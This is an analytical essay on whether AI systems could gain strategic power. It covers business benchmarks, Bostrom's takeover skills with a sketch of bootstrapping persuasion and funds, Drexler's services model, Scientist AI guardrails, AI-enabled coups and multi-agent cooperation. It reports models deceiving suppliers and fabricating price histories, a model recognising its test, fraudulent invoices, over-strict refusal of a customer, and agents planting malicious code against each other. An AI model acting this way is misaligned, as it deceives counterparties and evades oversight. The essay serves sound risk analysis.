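The best-known test is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model gets $500 and has a year to make money from a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, reliable ones can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average, compared with $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. Among record-setting models, the final balance has risen by about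 $822 a month.

Competition reduces these earnings. In September 2026, Andon Labs ran three newer models both alone and against each other at the same location (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone but $10,530 against the other two, a fall of 27%, as Drexler's distinction would predict. Skill still mattered, since GPT-6 Sol won three of the four contests. The scores reflect deception as well as strategy, because all three models deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Opus 5.5 made up price histories to use in bargaining.

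A model with high general ability can also do poorly in business. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the research organisation Epoch AI's general index, but Fable came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and considered whether its trading partners were fake. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Part of the poor result may therefore reflect suspicion rather than a lack of ability, though misjudging one's situation is also a strategic mistake.

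The results are worse with real money. In Anthropic's Project Vend, Andon Labs supplied the hardware and software for a vending machine run by Claude. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) recounts that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the bot into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. The reporters did this by repeatedly exploiting a weakness, even though they weren't better than the model at most cognitive tasks.

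Andon Labs began a larger trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, on 30 November 2026. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, a web host and the ability to create sub-agents. After 77 hours, all fifteen businesses had lost money (Faisal, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, 2026).

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
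|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by spending very little, but it lost sales by applying a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly, and once rejected a Santa actor who could have met the deadline. Fable made nearly all the sales, mostly permit reports for builders and funeral programmes, but it spent heavily on advertising. It turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

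Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and none earned anything in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 of work it hadn't done, and another model chose to sleep for more than 40 hours. The lack of earnings is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because few human founders would make a profit in their first three days either, and the rules banned cold outreach, a common way to find a first customer. But models also did badly on more ordinary work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The most favourable case is a café in Stockholm, where Andon Labs gave an AI agent named Mona the lease, a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon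 Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described good trade after two weeks, though a café has a fixed location and passing customers, which the online businesses lacked.

So far, models that are better than nearly everyone at mathematics have not become strong competitors in ordinary business. That could change quickly, since their scores in simulations have risen. But these results make it hard to assume that general ability automatically brings strategic skill.

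### Six skills and how one could produce another

Dominance may also not require outperforming humans in every domain. People have seized countries without being the best mathematicians, surgeons or poets in them. Bostrom lists six skills that would matter most to an AI trying to take control, and *Superintelligence 8* summarises what each is for. The last column of the table below adds ways one skill might lead to others.

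| Skill | Use in gaining control | What else it might produce |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving the system itself | Any skill that better training can supply |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Better use of the other five |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control and winning support | Help from researchers who can add missing skills |
| Hacking | Stealing computers and money | Resources for more training |
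| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance and space transport | Products to sell |
| Economic productivity | Making money | Hired specialists |

A system doesn't need all six skills at the start if it can use one to build others. The post gives the example of an AI with strong AI-research skills that builds the social skills it lacks. Such a system might start out much better than people at designing and training AI, but clumsy in conversation. It could train a new model on records of negotiations to predict which arguments change people's minds, then test the model on volunteers and retrain it to correct its mistakes. Once the model was persuasive enough, the system could use it to raise money for the computing power needed to develop the next missing skill.

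Each step has its own requirements, including computing power before the system has any money, data on how people react, and developers who either approve of the project or don't notice it. If there are four steps and each works 70% of the time, a single attempt succeeds 24% of the time. Ten independent attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one success, but the attempts would be independent only if nobody learned from the failures. If one exposed attempt led people to shut the system down, its chances would stay much closer to 24%.

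Some conversions also depend on other people's cooperation. One commenter on the reading-group post worried about an AI that could only trade shares but did so well enough to gather trillions of dollars. Another replied that governments would permanently close the stock markets before letting a single trader become so dominant. Money is useful only while others accept it. Intelligence amplification has an advantage here, because a system can improve itself on hardware it already controls without anyone's cooperation. This is one reason to think that intelligence amplification matters more than the other five, and that laboratories should be most careful about skill in AI research.

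Bostrom also argues that little ability is required if nobody resists. He imagines a "wise singleton", a patient actor that has no opponents and is careful about risks to its own survival, and asks what abilities it would need to take over much of the accessible universe. He concludes that human intelligence would be enough, and so would some sets of strong but narrow skills. The exercise assumes there is no opposition, so it can't show that such abilities would be enough on Earth. It does show that much of the need for superhuman ability comes from having rivals. A less capable system might therefore get further against disorganised opponents than a more capable one would against a prepared world.

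### Narrower thresholds

Carlsmith builds his case for concern on a selective set of abilities. He lists three conditions:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
- Agentic planning: the system is an agent, which plans and acts in pursuit of objectives.
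- Strategic awareness: the models of the world it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would happen if it gained and kept power over people and its environment.

A chess program plans, but it fails the last condition because it doesn't model how owning more computers would help it win. Being good at chess also doesn't bring much power. A system could meet all three conditions even if it wrote music badly and couldn't recognise a face.

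The models of 2026 are closer to meeting Carlsmith's conditions than to being superintelligent. Their results in cryptography have obvious uses in espionage, but they still plan poorly over long periods, as the business tests show. However, a model could meet the conditions without becoming good at everything.

These conditions are only the first of six premises in Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe, so he doesn't treat them as sufficient. The others concern the incentives to build such systems, the difficulty of making them safe, whether they would seek power in harmful ways, whether this would scale until people permanently lost control, and whether that would be an existential catastrophe. He put the probability that all six hold by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%. He also wonders whether AI overtaking humanity would require automating human thought more fully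 than his capability condition implies. Human power rests on a large economy with many kinds of work, and a system with only a few advanced skills might still depend on people for the rest.

In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, benwr (2025) suggests that people worried about AI agents should watch for "strategically superhuman" ones, which are "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". At present this would require predicting people well, persuading them, building coalitions, and gathering resources under plans that last for years. benwr's human examples are world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. An agent could be strategically superhuman even if it were hopeless at handling a Rubik's Cube, because it could pay or persuade someone else to solve the cube.

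In benwr's view, such agents mark the point where humanity could lose control, unless their goals are compatible with human interests or people can enforce limits on what they do. The serious risks would not begin before agents match humans at strategic action. AGI, by most definitions, could come before or after that. Benwr accepts that a system that beats the best humans at everything would also beat them at strategy, but it would have many irrelevant abilities too, and some of these might be harder to build.

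One of two objections from commenters was that AI would also help people plan. If the best human groups use it to improve, AI agents might never outperform them, however powerful AI became. benwr agreed that humans could stay ahead in principle but didn't put much hope in this, because AI agents could use most of the same aids. The exceptions benwr gave were brain implants and genetic enhancement, which only humans could use.

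Gooen objected that a small agent on his laptop with little money would achieve little, even if its goals were bad and nobody had limited its abilities. He also suspected an unstated assumption that an AI with good strategy would quickly dominate all human efforts. benwr answered that being strategically superhuman depends partly on an agent's situation, so the laptop agent would qualify only if it had the resources to rival the most capable human groups. Gooen remained doubtful, though he granted that a system with better strategy than people and $10 billion "could do a fair bit of damage", which is well short of dominance.

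benwr's answer deals with the laptop, but at a price. Once resources are part of the definition, crossing the threshold is no longer a fact about the model alone. The same software might cross it with a large budget and an internet connection and fall far below it without them, so a developer couldn't find out by testing the model in a laboratory. The definition also comes close to assuming success, like the second meaning of "better strategist" in the argument from the definition. It is still a useful guide to policy, because it implies that people can keep an agent below the threshold by limiting its money, permissions and contacts as well as its skill.

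### Whether the missing abilities would soon follow

If abilities arrive together, systems with a dangerous but selective set of skills may exist only briefly. In Bostrom's takeover story, for example, an AI that improves itself may go on to acquire the superpowers it lacks. Ordinary development might also fill such gaps, though more slowly, because companies train each new model on many kinds of task at once and have a reason to fix the weaknesses customers complain about. It would then matter little for long-term strategy whether the first dangerous system could also write good poetry, because its successor could.

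The business tests give some evidence on both sides. Scores on Vending-Bench 2 have risen along with the models' other abilities, which fits the view that skills improve together. But Fable placed twelfth despite being a leader in general ability, and Opus 5.5 made about $2,000 less than the older Opus 5. These results are consistent with developers improving some skills faster than others and sometimes losing ground on a few.

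An AI may also face a lasting obstacle to learning strategy. benwr points out that an AI improving itself very quickly would have to learn about people almost entirely from records, because real people react too slowly to take part in its training. Mathematics doesn't have this problem, since a computer can check a proof at once. benwr doubts that the obstacle would permanently prevent an AI from becoming superhuman at strategy, but it could cause a delay. Gooen thinks developers can partly get around it by testing models on forecasts, strategy games and predictions of what experts would conclude.

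The order in which abilities arrive could therefore matter more than how long the gaps last. If strategic skill comes late, people will already have superhuman tools for finding software flaws and designing defences when they first face an agent that can out-plan a government. If it comes early, they may face that agent while their computers still have many security flaws and most official measures of AI progress show that it can't yet do most people's jobs.

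## General capability without agency

An agent that can out-plan a government must have a goal, but the abilities it would use, such as research, persuasion and finding software flaws, don't obviously require one. If a set of systems could have all these abilities and still do only what people ask, a superintelligent agent would be one design among several, and developers could choose a different one. Drexler argued for this in detail in his 2019 report, calling the alternative "comprehensive AI services".

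### How the AI services model works

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. In his model, general intelligence belongs to the process that develops the services, and no single service needs to have it.

His account starts with how people already develop AI. The work divides into tasks such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips, none of which requires competence at everything. Developers automate these tasks bit by bit, and each improvement gives them better tools for the next. Progress could become extremely fast once AI does most of the work, without any system having to rewrite itself. People gradually move from writing code to describing what they want and judging the results.

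The same development services also build applications. Suppose a port wants software to schedule its cranes. Some services would work out what the port needs, and others would propose designs, train candidates, look for faults and test the best version before release. The finished product would only schedule cranes. If the port wanted help detecting customs fraud, it would order another product. Since building new services is itself a service, the range of tasks covered could keep growing. Drexler says the "comprehensive" in his model's name is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI.

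None of these products needs a goal that extends beyond its task. Drexler expects competition to discourage wider goals, because a component that spends computing time on anything outside its task will lose out to one that doesn't. He writes that well-optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument works only for bounded tasks. A client could also order a system to make as much money as possible, and Drexler admits that such systems present particularly difficult problems.

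Cancer research shows how Drexler's model differs from the familiar picture. Drexler quotes Soares imagining that someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer, an instruction that doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that developers would be unlikely to treat cancer research as a single task. Different systems would model cells, run experiments and compare proposals, while funders, doctors and regulators would oversee budgets and trials, as the law often already requires.

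### Why Drexler saw little use for AGI agents

Drexler rejects two reasons why AGI agents might be hard to avoid, namely that self-improving AI might inevitably turn into one and that such agents might be uniquely valuable. In the usual takeover story, a system becomes good at building AI before it becomes good at seizing power. Its developers would first have an excellent research tool, which they could use openly to speed up their work. Customers want things like a spacecraft design or good medical care, and services could provide either. Combining every ability in one agent would be harder, and developers could no longer test parts separately or have independent systems criticise each other's work.

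Drexler thought people would probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevented it, because many want to and advanced AI services would make it easier. He also conceded that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents".

Drexler similarly thinks competition gives leaders little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI systems, and he expects leaders to keep their authority. Armies let computers guide missiles because people are too slow, but strategic decisions usually allow more time. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader can choose among them quickly if necessary. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades of planning and revision, yet it provides for immediate retaliation.

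This argument is convincing about formal authority but less so about control. Suppose an AI adviser considers a thousand plans and shows a president the best five. The president has the final say, but the adviser has rejected the other 995, perhaps for reasons the president couldn't follow. If its suggestions keep working out, reviewing them may start to look like a waste of time. This is one way gradual disempowerment could happen. Consulting several independent advisers would help, and the services model makes this easier than a single general agent would.

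### Why people turn tools into agents

The debate over whether AI could remain a tool is older than Drexler's report. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that AGI could work like Google Maps, which ranks possible routes and lets the driver choose. In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool displays the result while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought the tool would be much safer, since it would have no motive to trick its user.

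*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that this arrangement won't last. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination, and would rather not drive. Human review also becomes a bottleneck as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes 60 minutes to do a job and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the whole process speeds up only about 6.6 times, and checking takes up 94% of the time. A competitor that skips the check gets the full hundredfold gain on the AI's work.

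People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess programs. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, and later players picked from moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. This is a problem for Drexler's picture of leaders choosing from a menu. But the comparison is imperfect, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, while a government has to decide which costs and risks are acceptable. That gives people a reason to stay involved even if they are worse than AI at working out the consequences.

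Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, when to look something up and how long to think about a question. He adds that an agent can always do a tool's job by only communicating, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool. This argument assumes the agent has learned when not to act. It is also only about performance, so a slightly better agent could still be a bad choice if its mistakes were much more harmful.

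A tool might even recommend that it be made into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a plan should make the best use of its owner's resources, which include the AI. A tool that honestly looks for the most efficient plan may therefore suggest letting it act directly, even if it has no desire for freedom.

### What companies had built by 2026

Language models changed this debate soon after Drexler's report appeared. In a retrospective four years later, he wrote that he had expected specialised services to come from specialised systems. Instead, he noted, a single general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still saw no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable than teams of task-focused ones. But he thought that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that people would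 probably build them.

His report had largely overlooked foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. These models could make automation spread suddenly instead of one task at a time. Suppose an economy has 500 tasks, and training a separate system for each costs $2 billion. Automating everything would cost $1 trillion, and companies would start with the most profitable tasks. Now suppose a foundation model costs $100 billion to train and another $100 million to adapt to each task. Automating the first task would cost far more, but the shared model would be cheaper overall from the 53rd task onwards, and automating all 500 would cost only $150 billion.

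Foundation models also make the services less independent. If a thousand products come from the same base model, they may share its flaws, and one system may miss a mistake for the same reason that another made it. Only a few companies can afford to train the best base models, so even a market with thousands of services could depend on a handful of firms and concentrate power in them. Drexler's model allows for this.

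By 2026, models commonly worked as agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says companies make their models agentic because customers want it and it makes business sense. It also argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants a different approach, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in April 2026 that agents with goals are "what the world is demanding and building". Gwern therefore predicted what companies would want more accurately than Drexler did.

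But this doesn't show that general capability requires goals. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, which involves no action in the world. The same model can summarise a report for one user and spend hours fixing software for another, depending on the instructions and permissions it gets. That fits Drexler's view that agents are one kind of product among others. But the ease of switching between these uses makes it harder to keep the most capable systems as tools.

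The evidence on strategic decisions is more favourable to Drexler. Some agents have run small businesses, including the café in Stockholm, but people set up these trials and could end them. Companies appear readier to delegate AI research. Wiblin says the leading companies are trying to get current models to design their successors as soon as possible. Drexler predicted automated AI research, but expected that people could guide and monitor it. Bengio calls using untrusted AI for this work the "most crazy, dangerous bet", because such systems may behave well only when they recognise a test.

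### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative, "Scientist AI", that is meant to keep agency out of the most capable part of an AI system. They argue that dangerous agency has three parts: intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They claim that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, but it could only answer questions and would have no goals.

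The system would have two components. A world model would generate theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine would use them to estimate the probability that an answer Y is true, given a question X. The system would treat written claims as evidence to explain. If someone wrote that a drug is safe, it would record that the person made this claim and separately estimate whether the drug is safe. A model trained to imitate text might instead learn to write as that person would, and acquire human motives as a result.

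In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally that such a predictor is unlikely to develop hidden goals. Training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. To cause the kinds of harm the proof covers, it would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The authors argue that this pattern is rare among the possible predictors at the start of training, and that nothing in training directly favors it. They prove that, under these assumptions, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is small. But the paper gives requirements for turning ordinary text into labelled evidence and no finished method for doing so, so the proof doesn't show that anyone can build the system.

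The predictor can also act as a guardrail, blocking answers or actions that look too dangerous. It compares the log-odds of harm if the system answers with the log-odds if it stays silent, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)). Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the system stays silent and 1% if it answers. The log-odds then rise by about 2.3, from −6.9 to −4.6. A guardrail with a threshold of 2 would block the answer, but one with a threshold of 3 would allow it. The predictor supplies the probabilities, but people choose the threshold and decide what counts as harm. *AI Safety* (2026) treats such a predictor as one part of a larger safety system that also includes independent verification and operational controls.

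One difficulty is that predictions can affect what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Several predictions might each come true if announced, so the system could influence events through which one it gave. The 2025 proposal deals with this by having the AI make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. But those predictions might be wrong in the real world, especially if many people acted on them.

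A system that can't experiment may also struggle to learn what causes what. Published experiments contain a lot of this information, and the system could suggest new ones for people to carry out. But this would bring back the human bottleneck, and an agent that ran its own experiments might learn faster. Agents more capable than the guardrail might also be able to fool it. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so safety would depend on Scientist AI keeping up with the best agents. Wiblin reports that LawZero, the organisation where Bengio leads this work, has raised about $35 million but would need billions for a frontier model.

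The biggest difficulty is that people can turn a good predictor into an agent. The 2025 proposal describes a program that repeatedly queries the predictor about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and reports the result back. The combined system acts toward a goal even though the predictor only answers questions. Bengio now plans to build an agent in roughly this way. It would use the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose what to do based on those estimates. He expects to be able to extend the safety guarantees to this agent, but LawZero says the 2026 argument doesn't by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

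### When people supply the goals

Even if Scientist AI worked perfectly, its owners could use it to do harm. For example, an honest answer about how to cripple a power grid may be more dangerous than a deceptive one. The 2026 proof explicitly excludes deliberate misuse, and the earlier proposal lists bioweapon design, tailored propaganda and ways to suppress political opposition among the possible dangers. Drexler similarly warned that advanced services could give more power to people with harmful aims.

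Carlsmith's conditions for a dangerous AI include advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A human group can supply the planning and awareness itself. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no aims of its own. The people behind it chose the target, gathered intelligence and spent years preparing the operation. An intelligence agency could use a much more capable system, also without aims of its own, to find weaknesses in many countries' infrastructure, and then decide which to exploit.

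In a sense, the agency and its AI form a single agent, so catastrophe still requires an agent. But whether the goals belong to the people or to the AI affects what others can do about them. Human conspirators have to communicate, recruit people and buy equipment, which gives investigators something to find. They are also subject to existing laws and have limited time to direct their systems. On the other hand, this danger could arrive sooner, because nobody has to build an AI that can form its own long-term plans.

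Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could let a small group seize a state. At present, even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or warn others. If a plot needs 50 people and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the plot has about an 8% chance of staying secret. If AI reduces the number to five, the chance rises to 77%. Real conspirators influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how much protection a state gets from the number of people a coup requires.

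The report describes three ways AI could remove that protection:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The people running an AI project could build in secret loyalties, for example in autonomous military robots.
- A few officials could get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion or hacking.

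Only the last of these could work with tools alone. AI soldiers and officials would have to be agents in the narrow sense of planning and carrying out orders, though a person would set their objectives. None of the three requires an AI that seeks power. Nor do they require a full superintelligence, since Forethought's summary focuses on systems that surpass top human experts in the areas that matter most for seizing power. It lists heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely to stage a coup.

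Obedient AI would make such a coup easier. An AI that refused illegal orders would help prevent one, but the person in charge might be able to retrain it. In his interview with Wiblin, Bengio said that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI is now probably more likely than loss of control. He thinks this partly because he believes he has found a way to prevent unintended loss of control, so people who doubt that Scientist AI will work have less reason to agree. He wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others.

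Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to the strongest systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical functions from several independent providers. Sharing access makes it harder for one group to gain a monopoly, but it also gives more people abilities they could misuse. This conflict is less severe if access can be granted to some of a system's abilities and not others. For instance, a legislature could have the same strategic adviser as the president, without either being able to get its help making a bioweapon.

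## When many AI systems count as one agent

If a president and a legislature each consult a copy of the same AI adviser, it isn't obvious whether they have two advisers or one. Two independent advisers could catch each other's mistakes, and neither would have a reason to help the other's client cheat, whereas a single adviser could steer both clients. The same question arises for a company staffed by AI and a market full of AI traders.

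### Criteria for unity

Outsiders can't directly observe whether a group of systems serves one coherent set of objectives, as a single agent does, but they can look for four signs:

- Shared objectives: the members want the same outcome. Identical instructions aren't enough, since two trading bots with the instruction "make your owner rich" may be rivals.
- Coordinated plans: the members divide up the work and adjust when one part fails.
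- Common origin: the members come from the same training and so have similar abilities, beliefs and habits.
- Binding agreements: members that want different things can commit to a joint plan and can't back out later.

Many AI systems count as one agent if they share objectives and coordinate their plans. Binding agreements can replace shared objectives, because systems that can't abandon a joint plan will act as if they all wanted it to succeed. A common origin makes these conditions more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the systems to act as one agent.

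A practical test of whether several AI systems count as one agent is to block or remove one of them. If they do, the others will reorganise and continue toward the same goal, whereas rivals will keep pursuing their own goals or take advantage of the gap.

| Case | Shared objectives | Coordinated plans | Common origin | Binding agreements | One agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million copies of one model | Only if training or instructions supply them | Only if the copies can communicate | Yes | Not by default | Depends on their objectives |
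| An orchestrator with sub-agents | Yes, set by the orchestrator | Yes | Usually | Rarely needed | Mostly |
| An automated firm | Yes, set by the owners | Yes | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| A market of rival agents | No | Only through prices and deals | Optional | For particular deals | No |

### Why rational agents need not form one agent

Drexler complains that informal discussions of AI safety often treat any system of highly intelligent, rational agents as one big agent. He calls the case for this "extraordinarily weak".

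His argument starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, it acts as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and maximised the expected value of that number. A program that never does anything meets these consistency conditions, and so does one that acts only once, because neither can contradict itself. A superhuman translator could meet them without pursuing anything beyond the next sentence. So every member of a group can be perfectly rational even if none has a goal broad enough to share.

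Even agents with broad goals can fail to act as one. Drexler notes that there is no standard way to add up different agents' utilities, and that rational agents can reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available one. Economists study this with the public goods game. Suppose two players get 10 points each and choose how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally. Each point a player contributes returns only 0.8 points to that player, so two selfish players contribute nothing and finish with 10 each. If both had contributed everything, they would have 16 each. A single agent that controlled both players and wanted the highest total would contribute everything.

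Voting can also leave a group without consistent preferences, even if every member's own preferences are consistent. Suppose three agents rank three plans as follows:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. B beats C with the votes of agents 1 and 2, and C beats A with the votes of agents 2 and 3. The majority's preferences are therefore circular, and no utility function can represent them, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. Anyone who controls the order of the votes can get any result. To get C, for example, they would hold a vote between A and B first, then one between the winner and C. Such a group would struggle to follow a long-term plan, and an outsider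 could easily manipulate it.

Drexler's most basic objection is that people can talk to separate agents separately. A client can ask one system for a plan and then pay its competitor to find the faults. Anyone who models the two as one entity assumes this second opinion doesn't exist. Drexler thinks designers can make collusion difficult by using many systems with different histories, information and objectives.

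This shows that a group of rational agents need not be a single agent, but it doesn't rule out the group becoming one. Drexler takes seriously the possibility that a unified agent could emerge without anyone intending to build it, since evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ones.

### How bargaining can turn many agents into one

The economist John Harsanyi reached a result in 1955 that seems to point the other way. Suppose that each member of a group is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and that the group's own preferences are too. Suppose also that the group respects unanimity: if all the members are indifferent between two options, so is the group, and if some prefer one option and nobody objects, the group prefers it. Then the group must act as if it maximised a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

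U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first member's utility and w₁ is the weight the group gives it. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but later authors proved the theorem in several ways.

The three voters can avoid their cycle by using such a sum, because utilities reflect how strongly each voter prefers one option to another and majority voting does not.

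| Agent | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum with equal weights | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| Sum with agent 2 counted twice | 18 | 25 | 18 |

With equal weights, the group consistently prefers A to B and B to C. If agent 2's preferences count twice, the group ranks B first. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so the members have to settle them by bargaining, or a powerful member has to impose them.

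Harsanyi assumes that the group is rational and doesn't show that any real group will be. But agents have a reason to make their group rational, because inconsistent groups waste opportunities. Suppose two agents share a computer that can run only one agent's job each day. The first agent gains 3 from using it on Monday or 1 from using it on Tuesday, while the second gains 1 on Monday or 3 on Tuesday. If the second agent gets Monday and the first gets Tuesday, each gains only 1, but if they swap days, each gains 3. A group that maximised the sum of their utilities would always make the swap.

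The agents also have to keep the bargain. Once the first agent has used the computer on Monday, it has a reason to seize it on Tuesday too. The voters have a similar problem. Agents 1 and 3 might agree on A, but agent 2 could then offer to join agent 3 in backing C, which both prefer to A. Agent 1 could then win agent 2 over to B, and agent 3 could bring agent 1 back to A. A binding first agreement would prevent this cycle.

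Harsanyi's theorem fails if the members have different beliefs and rely on their own subjective probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

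Both therefore prefer the bet, but no robot with fixed weights would carry it out. A robot with equal weights, for instance, would split the cake after seeing it, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient robot must give more weight over time to whoever made better predictions. It would still be one agent following one plan, even though its priorities shifted. Bob would want to cancel the deal as soon as he saw a red cake, so this arrangement also depends on a binding agreement.

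Drexler's and Harsanyi's claims are compatible because they make different assumptions about what a group's members can do. Drexler's safest components are fixed functions, which can't negotiate. Agents with memory, money and a way to send messages can bargain. If they can also enforce their deals, they may come to act as one agent even if they never want the same things.

### A million copies of one model

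Copies of a model start with the same training and much the same beliefs, so we might expect them to cooperate. In a public goods game between two copies, even a selfish copy could reason that the other will probably make the same choice it does. If they do choose alike, each gets more when both contribute everything than when both contribute nothing.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether models behave this way in 20-round public goods games. They told some models that they were playing against themselves and others that they were playing "another AI agent". The claim about playing themselves was false in the first two studies, where GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 played Qwen3, but it still changed contributions by as much as 4 points out of 10. In the first study, models told to prioritise collective welfare mostly gave less when they believed they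 faced themselves, while models given selfish instructions mostly gave more. After the researchers reworded the instructions, the effects shrank and the pattern changed.

In the third study, four real copies of one model played together. Sonnet 4 copies with cooperative instructions gave up to 2.5 points more per round if they knew who the others were. But Llama 4 copies that received only the rules ended up contributing almost nothing, whether or not they knew. These were small games with 2025 models, and only 7 of the 12 comparisons in the third study were statistically significant. Still, the games show that being copies isn't enough to make models cooperate.

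Other games don't suggest that cooperation comes automatically with a model's training either. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found that Anthropic's cooperated 69–72% of the time, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. According to Long and Teplica's summary of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series often defected in a public goods game, while models without explicit reasoning mostly cooperated. The setting also matters, as *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that repeated play and competition between groups sustained cooperation in two of the three models it tested.

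Copies can also fight when their instructions conflict. *When AI Agents Clash* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers put three Claude agents into the same software project without telling them about each other. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) explains that each agent had to convert the software from Python into a different language. Anthropic's account, quoted by skybrian, reports a "multiagent turf war" with every model tested. The agents disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly killed competing processes and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Sometimes they explained their goals and coordinated instead. The researchers had chosen jobs that could not all succeed, so this was a hard test of cooperation.

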